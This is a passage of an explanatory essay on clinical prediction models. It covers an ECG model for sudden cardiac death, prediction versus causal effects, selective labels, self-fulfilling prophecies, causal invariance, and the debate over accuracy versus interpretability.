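One reviewer called these comparisons "forced" and suggested moving them to a supplement or removing them. The team replied that no single definition of sudden cardiac death is perfect. Death certificates cover everyone but can include deaths unrelated to heart rhythm. Recorded rhythms are what a defibrillator treats, but they exist only for patients who were being monitored at the time. Detailed investigations are more careful but cover few people. The argument is good, because a quirk of Swedish death certificates could not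 easily explain success on all three definitions.

The reviewer also asked why the draft model predicted dangerous rhythms better in the United States (AUC 0.792) than in Sweden (0.743), where the team had trained it. Obermeyer's team gave two reasons. Risk varied more among the American patients, which makes them easier to rank. American hospitals are also paid more when they record these rhythms, so they probably look for them more often. The first reason has some support, since predicted risks were spread more than four times as widely in the American data. The team could not check the second because the Swedish records included only a handful of patients with portable heart monitors.

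The draft's Swedish threshold, a predicted risk of 4%, flagged 1.8% of the Swedish sample but 22.6% of the American one. An American hospital that adopted it would have to follow up more than a fifth of its patients.

### Does the model predict faulty rhythms or general ill health?

A model that only recognised very ill people would also predict deaths that no defibrillator could prevent. The team therefore tested the model on cardiac arrests in Taiwan that were not caused by abnormal heart rhythms. In the draft, its AUC for these was 0.585 (confidence interval 0.545 to 0.662), compared with 0.769 for arrests that were. The model was much better at predicting the arrests it was meant to predict, though it still did slightly better than chance on the others.

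The Swedish results are less reassuring. In Obermeyer and Gossen's draft figures, which adjust for age and sex, flagged people without a defibrillator were 5.4 percentage points more likely than unflagged people to die suddenly within a year, but 23.7 points more likely to die of any cause. The relative difference was larger for sudden death, roughly thirteenfold compared with sixfold, so the model responds to something more specific than frailty. But most deaths in the flagged group were not recorded as sudden, and a defibrillator might not have prevented them.

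The other reviewer noticed a related pattern. In the Swedish group with the highest predicted risk, sudden deaths rose steeply but recorded dangerous rhythms rose less, which might mean that more of these deaths had other causes. The team replied that high-risk patients may die before anyone can record the rhythm. In a simulation, a drop of about 10% in testing among the riskiest tenth of patients was enough to produce the same pattern. The team's explanation is therefore possible, but so is the reviewer's, which the researchers added to the paper.

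After publication, the physicians Marine, Prasad and Mandrola raised further objections in *Can AI tell you who needs an ICD?* They point out that a defibrillator may not prevent even a death from ventricular fibrillation. If a blocked artery caused the rhythm, a shock can correct it, but the patient may still die unless doctors open the artery.

They also warn that the ECGs may contain traces of treatment that doctors gave because they were already worried about a patient, so the model could be detecting the doctors' concern. The team removed the most obvious trace by excluding from the training data any ECG recorded after a defibrillator was implanted. But drugs can also alter an ECG, and Obermeyer and Gossen describe a separate model that detects the effects of certain drugs from the tracing alone. The model's success in other countries does not rule this out, because doctors there prescribe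 many of the same drugs.

### Turning a low-risk heartbeat into a high-risk one

To find out what the model was responding to, the team used morphing, much as Mullainathan and Ludwig had with mug shots. They first trained a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress each heartbeat into a short list of numbers and rebuild it from them. Changing the numbers slightly produces a slightly different heartbeat that still looks realistic.

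Let z be the list of numbers, g(z) the heartbeat that the autoencoder builds from it, and r the risk that the first model assigns to that heartbeat. In outline, each step of the morphing is

z_new = z + η ∇r(g(z))

where the gradient ∇ points towards higher risk and η is a small step size. The program starts from a real low-risk heartbeat and repeats the step, several thousand times according to Code & Cure. Played in order, the results form a film of a heartbeat becoming more dangerous in the model's estimation.

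Some of the changes were familiar to cardiologists. The heart's electrical activity shifted towards the left, which doctors call left axis deviation. Part of the waveform also grew less than it should from one chest lead to the next, which can indicate a poor blood supply to the heart.

One change was new. It appeared during the QRS complex in aVL, a lead that records the heart's electrical activity from the upper left. The QRS complex is the tall spike that occurs as the signal to contract spreads through the lower chambers. In a low-risk heartbeat, the line falls sharply from its peak and dips below the baseline before returning, whereas in a high-risk heartbeat it slopes down more gradually and never dips below. Obermeyer and Gossen call this a slurred downstroke and say it is "pretty obvious" once someone has pointed it out. It is therefore one of the factors that nobody had noticed but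 that ordinary words can describe.

The team turned the description into two measurements that anyone can calculate from an ECG. The first difference measures how much the voltage changes from one moment to the next, and the second difference measures how abruptly that change speeds up or slows down. Both are lower when the downstroke is slurred.

A reviewer objected that a missing dip in aVL often accompanies left axis deviation and a known fault in the heart's electrical conduction, so the sign might already be known in another form. The team responded with an added-value regression that included the axis, heart rate and other standard ECG measurements. When the first difference in aVL was one standard deviation lower, the yearly risk of sudden death was about 0.10 percentage points higher. The corresponding effect for the axis was 0.08 points. The second difference in aVL had no clear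 effect on sudden death after these adjustments, though it helped predict dangerous rhythms. The slur therefore seems to add some predictive information to the known signs, but not much for any one patient.

### How much of the model the new sign explains

The other reviewer was surprised that a single lead could matter so much, and asked how well aVL and the other leads performed alone. The team calculated the two new measurements in every lead and trained 12 more models, each on the full waveform from one lead. The results, all from the draft, show that the new sign captures little of the model.

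| What the prediction uses | AUC | Sudden deaths per year among the riskiest 1.8% |
|---|---|---|
| First difference in aVL | 0.58 | 1.4% |
| Second difference in aVL | 0.58 | 1.6% |
| Model trained on all of aVL | 0.79 | 3.0% |
| Models trained on one other lead | 0.78 to 0.82 | 2.1% to nearly 5% |
| Full model, all 12 leads | 0.84 | 6.1% |

In their reply, the researchers put the AUC of the new features at around 0.60, which is 0.10 above chance, while the full model's is 0.34 above chance. Even the model trained only on lead aVL does far better than the measurements of the slur. If a cardiologist selected patients by the slur alone, about 1.5% of them would die suddenly each year, roughly three times the average but only a quarter of the rate among patients the full model flags.

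The team acknowledges that the two measurements are a simple proxy for the shape seen in the morphing, and that the shape is only part of the signal. They named the shape to suggest ideas about the heart, not to replace the model.

Known factors explain part of the gap between 0.60 and 0.84. The full model also responds to known signs such as axis deviation, and it may pick up a patient's age, as the retinal network did. An added-value regression that counted the slur among the known factors would show how much of the gap is still unexplained. According to Scientific American, decades of research had found no ECG pattern that reliably identified people at high risk. Known ECG signs are therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap, and most of what the model uses probably still has no name.

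The signal is also spread across more leads than the morphing suggested. The slur was easiest to see in aVL, but the same two measurements predicted sudden death about as well in most other leads, and slightly better in some. The researchers wrote that this challenged what they had believed. The feature a person notices most in a morphed heartbeat may not contribute most to the prediction.

They suggest that the signal is widespread because some process affects the whole heart muscle. That is possible, but the leads overlap because they all record the same heartbeats. A drug, the patient's age or the recording equipment could also affect every lead.

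Anyone with ECGs and outcomes can test the slur, the named part of the signal, but another hospital cannot test the model that produced the main results, because the team published its code without the model's weights. This disappointed one of the reviewers. Obermeyer replied that the team wanted to release the weights but was unsure how European privacy law would apply to a model trained on patients' data. Independent testing would be especially useful because Obermeyer is chief science officer of Dandelion Health, the company that maintains the American dataset.

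### Scar tissue, defibrillators and the missing trial

The team hypothesises that fibrosis, a fine scarring spread through the heart muscle, scatters the electrical signal. This would explain the slurred downstroke and why a dangerous rhythm might start. Among patients who had also had magnetic resonance imaging, Obermeyer and Gossen report mild, diffuse scarring in 33% of the high-risk patients and none of the others. But no one has yet confirmed the scarring by examining heart tissue. The researchers are linking their data to biopsies held in Lund, and they revised the paper to emphasise that the idea is speculative. Even if biopsies confirm the fibrosis, it may explain the slur but not the rest of the model's signal.

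The evidence that flagged people would benefit from a defibrillator is also indirect. Some of them already had one, so the team compared their death rate with the rate expected from adding the separate increases associated with being flagged and having a defibrillator. In the draft's figures, adjusted for age and sex, 0.44% of unflagged people without a defibrillator died suddenly each year. Being flagged added 5.41 percentage points and having a defibrillator added 0.54, so the expected rate for people with both was 6.39%. The actual rate was 3.43 points lower, at 2.96%, a reduction of 54%. The published estimate of the reduction is 54.4%.

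A reviewer asked why defibrillators appeared to raise the risk of sudden death among unflagged people. The team explained that doctors give the devices to people they believe are in danger, often for reasons that neither the ECG nor the ejection fraction captures. But those choices can also make defibrillators look helpful among flagged people.

The draft's figures for deaths of all kinds suggest that this happened. Flagged people with defibrillators had a yearly death rate 13.7 percentage points lower than expected, but only 6.4% were expected to die suddenly. A defibrillator prevents sudden deaths by correcting the heart's rhythm, so much of the difference must have another explanation, unless death certificates mislabel most deaths of this kind. For example, doctors may avoid implanting defibrillators in patients who are likely to die soon of something else.

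The team defends the method by noting that it gives roughly the right answer for people with a low ejection fraction, for whom randomised trials have measured the benefit. This is useful evidence, but doctors routinely offer those people a defibrillator. A flagged person with a normal ejection fraction would have received one for a less common reason, so the method could be wrong about that group.

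Only a trial that randomly assigns flagged people to receive a defibrillator or not can settle the question, because a high risk of dying does not guarantee a benefit from the device. Nobody has completed such a trial. Jang reports that earlier markers also seemed to predict sudden death well, but that trials failed to show that defibrillators helped the people those markers identified. Marine and colleagues add that patients in the comparison group should still be able to get a defibrillator if they develop an accepted reason for one.

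Obermeyer and Gossen describe a first step that involves no surgery. Hospitals in Sweden, the United States and Taiwan would run the model on stored ECGs, then ask a random sample of high-risk patients and some low-risk ones to wear a heart monitor for two to four weeks. If the model is right, the monitors should record dangerous rhythms more often in the high-risk group, including rhythms that nobody would otherwise have noticed.

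## Deciding whether the decision needs a cause or only a predictor

The heart-tracing model predicts who will die suddenly, but a cardiologist needs to know who would live longer with a defibrillator. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the difference with two decisions about rain. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast, because umbrellas don't affect the weather. A government deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain, which even the most accurate forecast can't show.

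### Where the forecast enters the decision

Let Y be the outcome, X₀ the decision and π(X₀, Y) the payoff. The payoff changes with the decision as follows:

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) · (∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term is the direct value of acting. It depends on Y, since an umbrella is worth carrying only if it rains, so estimating it requires a prediction of Y. The second term contains ∂Y/∂X₀, the effect of the action on the outcome, so estimating it requires causal knowledge. The second term is zero for the umbrella, and the first is zero for the rain dance if we ignore the cost of the dancers.

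Kleinberg and colleagues apply this to hip and knee replacements under Medicare, the American public insurance for older people. Recovery takes months, so the operation is futile for someone who dies soon afterwards. They trained a model on the insurance records of 65,395 patients and tested it on 32,695 others. Of all patients, 4.2% died between one and twelve months after surgery, compared with 24.2% of the tenth the model ranked riskiest. In a simulation, giving those operations to eligible patients of ordinary risk avoided 10,512 futile operations a year and freed $158 million. It also postponed surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived, nearly four for each futile operation avoided.

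Even this example relies on some causal knowledge, because a forecast is enough only when somebody already knows what the action does. The researchers left out deaths in the first month because the surgery might have caused them. They also had to consider whether the riskiest patients gain the most from a new joint. Visits for joint pain, physical therapy and injections did not vary significantly with predicted risk, which is indirect evidence that these patients do not gain the most.

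### Ranking by risk and ranking by benefit

Most treatment decisions need both a forecast and an estimate of the treatment's effect. In a hypothetical example, a hospital can treat only one of two groups of 100 patients. Group A's patients resemble patient A, and group B's resemble patient B.

| Patient | Risk of death untreated | Risk of death treated | Deaths prevented per 100 treated |
|---|---|---|---|
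| A | 40% | 38% | 2 |
| B | 15% | 5% | 10 |

A perfectly accurate risk model would rank A first, but eight more patients would die if the hospital treated A instead of B. The hospital should rank patients by the treatment effect, shown in the last column.

Ranking by risk gives the same order as ranking by benefit if the treatment cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion. If it removed a quarter of the risk, A would gain 10 points and B fewer than 4. Something like this is plausible for cholesterol-lowering drugs. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) expect these drugs to help most patients at high risk of heart disease more than those at low risk. Bail is a more extreme case because jailing a defendant until trial removes nearly all of the risk that he will miss a hearing, so the effect of jailing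 on attendance is about equal to the risk.

Nobody knows how the benefit of a defibrillator varies with the model's score. A flagged patient whose heart would stop because of a blocked artery might be like A, in that their risk is high but the device would barely reduce it.

The unnamed factor does not have to be a cause to help decide whom to treat. C-reactive protein can help doctors choose whom to treat with statins, although lowering the protein would probably not prevent heart disease. The doctors need to know that statins work in people with high levels of the protein, which is a causal claim about statins. A hospital that wanted to treat the factor directly, for example by preventing the scarring that may cause the slurred heartbeat, would also need to know that the factor causes the outcome it predicts.

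### Why asthma seemed to protect people from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Gregory Cooper and colleagues published a comparison of the methods in 1997. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a kind of weighted sum. Yet the project chose logistic regression for use on patients, as Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015).

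Another program in the project was less accurate but produced rules that people could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the project's doctors thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma notice breathing trouble and seek care sooner, and hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate below that of other patients. If a hospital had followed the rule and sent them home, they would have lost the care that reduced their risk.

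The pattern of care is hidden inside the predicted risk. If t is the care a patient receives,

P(death | asthma) = Σ_t P(death | asthma, t) · P(t | asthma)

Suppose that 95% of asthmatic patients receive intensive care, and that 5% die with it and 25% would die without it. The recorded death rate is then about 6%, well below the 11% for all patients in one of the project's datasets. A model that predicts 6% is accurate as long as hospitals keep treating asthmatics the same way. If a hospital sends them home because of that prediction, their risk rises to 25%.

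The neural networks had presumably learned the same pattern. The researchers could have corrected it, for instance by retraining the networks without asthmatic patients. They rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed correcting. If pregnant women also received unusually prompt treatment, a network might have rated them low-risk too without anyone knowing.

Caruana's team returned to the data two decades later with a model that was both accurate and readable. It has the form

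log( p / (1 − p) ) = β₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where p is the probability of death and each fⱼ is a curve showing how one variable, such as age, raises or lowers the risk. The last sum covers a few pairs of variables, which the team plotted as heat maps. On 4,352 test patients its AUC was 0.858, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and two less readable methods (0.846 and 0.849). The asthma pattern appeared again. So did two similar ones that the original project had not noticed, since the model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain.

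An expert can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. The expert must judge how far to raise it, because the data contain little about asthmatics who went without intensive care. Dropping the variable and retraining the model may not remove the pattern. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing a correlated variable changes the remaining curves, so the retrained model could, for example, partly use wheezing in place of asthma.

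Caruana concludes that models used on patients should be readable, because nobody can list in advance every group whose treatment has hidden its risk. The philosopher Alex John London, who argues that accuracy can matter more than explanation, thinks the network correctly predicted who dies given the care that patients normally receive. Those predictions could help a hospital find people for whom normal care is not enough. London adds that every patient's outcome reflects treatment, so the scores did not measure anyone's untreated risk. If the data had recorded treatments in enough detail, he argues, even a simple model would have learned that asthmatics outside intensive care were in danger.

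If hospitals sent nearly every asthmatic to intensive care, the few who did not go were probably the mildest cases. Their death rate would then understate the risk that the other asthmatics would face without intensive care.

The two men disagree more about the safeguard than about the model. In his slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana describes it as a good model for health insurers that needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. An insurer wants to predict deaths under normal care, whereas a doctor may be about to change that care. Reading the model showed which patients were at risk from the confusion. But anyone who knew the patients had been treated could have seen, without reading the model, that their outcomes might not show who could safely go home. With an unnamed factor in an image, there is no curve to inspect, so people have to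 reason from how the patients in the data were treated.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

A court that trains a model on past cases knows what released defendants did, but not what jailed defendants would have done. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It causes errors when judges base their decisions partly on something the records leave out.

In a hypothetical group of 100 defendants with identical records, judges release the 50 whose families come to court and jail the rest. Of those released, 10% miss a later hearing, while 40% of those jailed would have missed one if released. A model trained on the released defendants predicts a 10% risk for everybody with this record, but if the court released all 100, the rate would be 25%. If Y is a missed hearing and x is the record, P(Y | x, released) is 10% and P(Y | do(release), x) is 25%. Testing the model on other released defendants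 would not reveal the error, because judges selected them in the same way.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, reduced the problem by using the fact that courts assign cases to judges nearly at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose that, out of 100 defendants each, a lenient judge releases 90 and a strict judge 80. The researchers can let the model pick the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90, treat those 10 as jailed, and compare crime among the remaining 80 with crime among the strict judge's 80. Everyone in both groups was actually released, so the researchers don't have to guess what jailed defendants would have done if released.

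The study's simulations suggest that using the model's ranking could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and these gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities. These figures are less certain than the comparison between judges because they involve releasing some people whom judges had jailed, and so depend on an estimate of what those people would have done.

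Lenders have the same gap in their data, since nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides* points out that only lenient decisions can produce visible mistakes, which may push decision-makers to be harsher. A lender that retrains its model only on its own approved loans will keep rejecting a group it has misjudged, because it never gets the repayment data that would correct the mistake.

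### Predictions that make themselves true

A model can also look more accurate because its use has caused harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues imagine a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer people with end-stage cancer because the treatment has side effects. The hospital trains a model to predict six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and gives radiotherapy only to patients with the best forecasts. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to it. Without radiotherapy, more of them die within six months, as the model predicted.

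The numbers below are invented. There are 100 patients with each type of tumour, and radiotherapy does nothing for the slow-growing ones.

| Policy | Survivors, slow-growing tumours | Survivors, fast-growing tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

The new policy causes 20 more deaths, yet the AUC rises because the gap between the two groups has widened. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was working better.

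A model can also appear to get worse because it is helping patients. If doctors use it to give an effective drug to high-risk patients who previously went untreated, those patients' outcomes become more like everyone else's. The model's AUC then falls, and a hospital might withdraw it even though it was saving lives. *Performative paternalism* describes a similar effect in pandemic forecasting, where people who see conditions worsening may follow distancing rules more closely, making the forecast too pessimistic.

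In simulations by van Amsterdam's team, harmful policies sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects. Their proofs cover a simple case where patients differ in one yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one.

In the example, the model predicts that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive, but only 20% do once they lose radiotherapy. Such miscalibration can warn of harm, but it would also appear if the policy had saved lives. The team proves that a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction cannot have improved treatment decisions, because either nobody's treatment changed or treatment changed only for patients it doesn't affect. They recommend giving the model to randomly chosen caregivers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

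The problem is most severe when doctors act on a prediction of death. In *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, Mertens, King and colleagues (2021) consider patients in a coma whose doctors expect a poor outcome and therefore withdraw life support. The patient dies whether or not the prediction was right. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* also counts as self-fulfilling those cases in which the patient would have died anyway and the prediction affected only how they died. In the records, these cases look the same as those in which the patient would have recovered, so doctors cannot learn from either.

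Such a prediction can stay in use after the conditions that made it true have changed. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model used to exclude patients from ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, if their predicted chance of survival is below 10%. Suppose this rules out people who have had stem-cell transplants. If the machines later improve enough to save them, the hospital will not find out, because it no longer gives them ECMO.

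### Changing the marker without changing the outcome

People can also change the marker itself. In the pneumonia data, patients had a lower predicted risk if nobody had measured their blood urea nitrogen, a sign of kidney function. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors did not order the test for patients who looked healthy, so a missing result reflected a doctor's judgement. If a hospital stopped ordering the test to save money, the model would assign lower risks to its patients, although none of them would be any healthier.

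Unlike anyone in that example, a borrower may try to deceive the model. Careful people take longer over a loan application because they read the terms, so a lender's model might find that slow applicants rarely default. Once applicants learn this, careless ones can leave the form open for an hour. P(default | slow) was low when slowness was a sign of care, but P(default | do(slow)) is the same as the overall default rate. *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics* lists manipulability among the issues that arise when predictions guide policy.

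If the factor caused repayment, such as a steady income, people who changed it would become safer borrowers. An unnamed marker is harder to manipulate on purpose because nobody knows what to change. But people can still change it by accident, as the hospital did, and they would then find it harder to work out why the predictions were no longer accurate.

### Evidence that a factor is a cause

The most direct way to show that a factor X causes an outcome Y is to change X at random. If a coin toss decides who has X, no confounder can influence X, so P(Y | X = x) equals P(Y | do(X = x)). Researchers can do this only if they know how to change X. Ludwig and Mullainathan could randomly alter how well groomed a face looked because they had already named the trait.

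Researchers could run a randomised trial of defibrillators among flagged patients without naming the factor. The trial would show whether the device helps people with high scores, which would be enough for choosing whom to treat. It would not show whether the slurred heartbeat, or whatever else the model responds to, causes sudden death.

Where randomising the factor is impossible, researchers can look for relationships that stay the same when conditions change. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from the fact that if we know all the direct causes of an outcome, then interfering with anything except the outcome itself leaves the relationship between those causes and the outcome unchanged. In the simplest version, there are weights γ such that in every setting e

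Yᵉ = μ + Xᵉγ + εᵉ

where the variables with non-zero weights are the direct causes. The distribution of X may differ between settings. The weights and the distribution of the unexplained part ε must be the same in all of them, and ε must be independent of the causes.

The method tests every possible set of variables and rejects any whose relationship to the outcome differs between settings. It reports as causes only the variables that appear in every remaining set. In one gene-knockout dataset, a gene's activity varied more in the experiments where researchers had disabled other genes than in ordinary cells. When Peters and colleagues accounted for a second gene's activity, the difference was no longer significant, so the second gene remained a plausible cause.

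The two invented hospitals show that a genuine cause can fail this test when researchers examine it without the other causes. The scanner mark fails because it goes with a high death rate only in the first hospital. But scarring, which is a cause of death, also fails, because patients without it die more than twice as often in the first hospital as in the second. The hospitals differ in how ill patients are on arrival, which also affects deaths. Scarring and severity might pass as a pair, but only if somebody had recorded severity.

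A factor can also pass without being a cause. If every hospital inserts chest drains by the same rule, drains will have the same relationship to collapsed lungs everywhere. In the simplest version of the model, if settings do not differ at all, the data cannot rule out any set of variables, and the method reports no causes. The method also assumes that nothing has interfered directly with the outcome and, in its main form, that no hidden confounder influences it. It needs a list of candidate variables, so researchers would have to turn an unnamed pattern into a measurement before testing it, as Obermeyer's team did with the slur.

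### What a system must have learned to cope with change

If causal relationships survive changes that break other associations, a system that copes with many such changes may have learned those relationships. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a version of this. Its agent observes part of its environment and makes a decision to maximise a measure of success. The agent's regret, δ, is how far its expected success falls short of the best possible. The paper considers "local" interventions, which fix a variable or alter it by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, and random mixtures of these.

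Their first theorem is that if someone knows the agent's best decision under every such mixture, they can in almost all cases reconstruct the full causal model of everything that affects success. This includes which variables cause which and how strongly, even for variables the agent never sees. A second theorem covers imperfect agents. If regret is at most δ under every mixture, the reconstructed probabilities P′ satisfy

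| P′(vᵢ | paᵢ) − P(vᵢ | paᵢ) | ≤ γ(δ)

where vᵢ is the value of a variable and paᵢ are the values of its direct causes. The bound γ(δ) is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. Some weak causal links may be impossible to recover. The third theorem runs in the other direction: anyone who has the causal model can work out good decisions for all these changes.

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its guess. Suppose an agent scores a point for correctly guessing whether a patient will recover. We tell it that, with probability p, everyone will receive a drug, and that otherwise something will prevent anyone from recovering. If q is the chance of recovery when everyone gets the drug, the overall chance is pq, so the best guess changes from "no" to "yes" when pq passes one half. If the agent switches at p = 0.625, then q = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.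 This q is P(recovery | do(drug)), a causal quantity, and we obtained it only by watching the agent's guesses.

The theorems rest on several assumptions:

- The agent does well under all mixtures of local interventions on all the relevant variables, and knows which one has taken place.
- The best decision depends on the environment. If one decision were always best, the agent could succeed without learning anything.
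- The decision does not change the part of the environment that determines success. Guessing a diagnosis meets this condition, but choosing a treatment that alters the patient's health does not. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases but have not proved it in this paper.

A model trained on one fixed dataset and tested on held-back patients from the same hospitals does not satisfy the first assumption. The test shows only that the model predicts well under one set of conditions, which it could do by using a shortcut. Usually it could not have learned the causal model from that data anyway. Suppose that of 100 people, 40 have both a marker and a disease, 40 have neither, 10 have only the marker and 10 have only the disease. Giving everyone the marker would raise the disease rate from 50% to 80% if the marker causes the disease, with no confounding, but would leave it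 at 50% if the disease causes the marker. Both explanations fit these numbers perfectly, so training on more such people could not show which is right without further assumptions or data from changed conditions.

Testing a model in a few more places helps, but it falls far short of covering every mixture of interventions. The heart-tracing model passed tests of how it ranked patients in two other countries, but the Swedish threshold in the draft version did not suit the American patients. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer kinds of change to have learned some causal knowledge, but their theorem does not establish which parts.

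Even when the theorem applies, "learned a causal model" means only that someone could work out the model from the agent's decisions, not that the agent stores it in a form people can read. *General agents contain world models* (2025) and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) continue this line of work. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" remains ambiguous and that even a rule for choosing actions can be viewed as containing one implicitly. A developer's claim that a medical system has a world model therefore does not show that any particular factor in it is a cause.

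## Whether to accept an accurate system that cannot be explained

Suppose a model has predicted well at several hospitals, the decision needs only a forecast, and nobody can say what the model responds to. A hospital could use it anyway, or choose a readable model that may be less accurate. Alex John London made the best-known case for choosing accuracy in 2019. Most of his critics agree that accuracy matters, but they dispute how much of it a readable model loses and question how anyone can tell where an opaque one will stop working.

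### London's argument

London begins with why people expect experts to explain themselves. A structural engineer can say why a bridge will hold because engineers know nearly all the causes that matter and can calculate how a design will behave under load. London's first premise is that medicine lacks such complete knowledge of causes. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach the last stage of trials fail.

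His second premise is that treatments based on plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, but trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because more of them were developing cancer and dying than in the comparison group.

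The third premise is that doctors' own judgement is opaque. Patients often differ from the people in trials, so doctors adjust for age or other illnesses using associations they may be unable to state. An equally qualified colleague might decide differently, and the reasons a doctor gives afterwards may not be what led to the decision. A hospital can at least measure a model's accuracy and try to improve it.

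A less accurate model misses more disease or leads to needless tests for more healthy people. London therefore argues that a blanket preference for simpler models is a "lethal prejudice" unless someone can show a benefit that makes up for the lost accuracy.

His conclusion is narrower than that phrase suggests. He wants regulators to limit each system to the tasks researchers have tested it on, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. The tests should use data from varied places, look for circumstances in which accuracy drops sharply, and compare the system with usual care in trials that measure what happens to patients.

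The mastectomy example is a better argument for testing treatments than for accepting opaque models. The surgeons' mistake was to act on an untested theory, and critics of opaque models do not propose skipping the tests. The theory also made a definite claim about cancer, which is why a trial could refute it. The premise about doctors is stronger, because a hospital that rejects the model will rely on doctors instead. But doctors make different mistakes, so one may catch another's. If 500 hospitals buy the same model, it will make the same mistake in all of them.

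### The comparison with drugs

Aspirin's effects vary between patients, but the molecule is the same in every hospital, so an old trial still applies to the tablets a hospital buys today. A model's predictions also depend on how staff collected the data, including the scanner, its software and the rules for deciding whom to scan. Any of these can change after a trial, so an old test of a model may not apply when the same model is used with different equipment.

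Aspirin also differs because doctors knew what they were giving, even though they did not know how it worked. With an unnamed factor, they do not know which part of the input has the effect. A closer comparison is a plant extract that relieves pain although nobody has isolated the active ingredient. A trial could show that the extract works, but doctors could only find out whether next year's harvest is as strong by trying it on patients again.

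London uses an example from Aristotle that has the same limit. An experienced healer may know that chicken keeps people healthy without knowing that it does so because it is lean. Aristotle thought such a healer would often do better than someone who knew only the theory. But if there is no chicken, the healer has no way to choose a substitute.

Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, reply to London that models, unlike drugs, can make decisions. A phone app, for example, can screen for diabetic eye disease in places without ophthalmologists. They imagine a model that mistakes COVID-19 for a cold, so that a patient who needs a ventilator goes home. A doctor who could read the model and see that its reasoning was faulty deserves more blame than one who had no way of knowing. Opacity therefore affects who is responsible for a mistake, which the usual methods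 of assessing drugs do not address.

Anyone who would accept an opaque model because doctors accept drugs they do not understand should also ask for the kind of trial that drugs go through, which many models have not had. Babic, Gerke and colleagues pointed out in *Science* in 2021 that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared most medical devices based on machine learning through a route that usually requires no clinical trial. The maker only has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

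### How much accuracy a readable model loses

London's argument matters only if the readable model is less accurate. The computer scientist Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that this is necessarily so, particularly when the data are a table of meaningful variables. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It takes in more than 130 pieces of information. On data from Broward County in Florida, a model with three rules had similar error rates. It predicts an arrest within two years for

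- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and
- anyone with more than three previous offences.

An algorithm found these rules by searching for the list that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if doing so reduces errors by at least one percentage point.

This example is weak evidence about opaque machine learning, because COMPAS is opaque only because its owner keeps it secret. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin writes that it would count as interpretable if the company published it. Better evidence comes from a contest that the credit-scoring company FICO ran in 2018. The organisers asked entrants to build an opaque model of who would default on credit and then explain it. Rudin's team built a readable model instead, and she reports no difference in performance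 between the two approaches. Caruana's readable pneumonia model also performed as well as less readable methods.

People can also make a model more accurate if they can read it. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on any fixed set of data. The team improved performance much more by reading the results and correcting the errors they found in the data and their false assumptions about where it came from.

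Rudin also gives a general reason to expect that a model can be both accurate and readable. A finite set of data usually allows many models that are almost equally accurate but make different predictions. She calls these models the Rashomon set, and argues that if the set is large and varied enough, it probably includes a simple model. This does not guarantee that such a model exists or that anyone can find it.

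Rudin responds to the claim that opaque models uncover hidden patterns by arguing that a readable model might find the same ones. That is plausible for tables of named variables, but the evidence from images and heart tracings supports it less. For example, the formula for the slurred heartbeat predicted sudden death much less well than the full model did.

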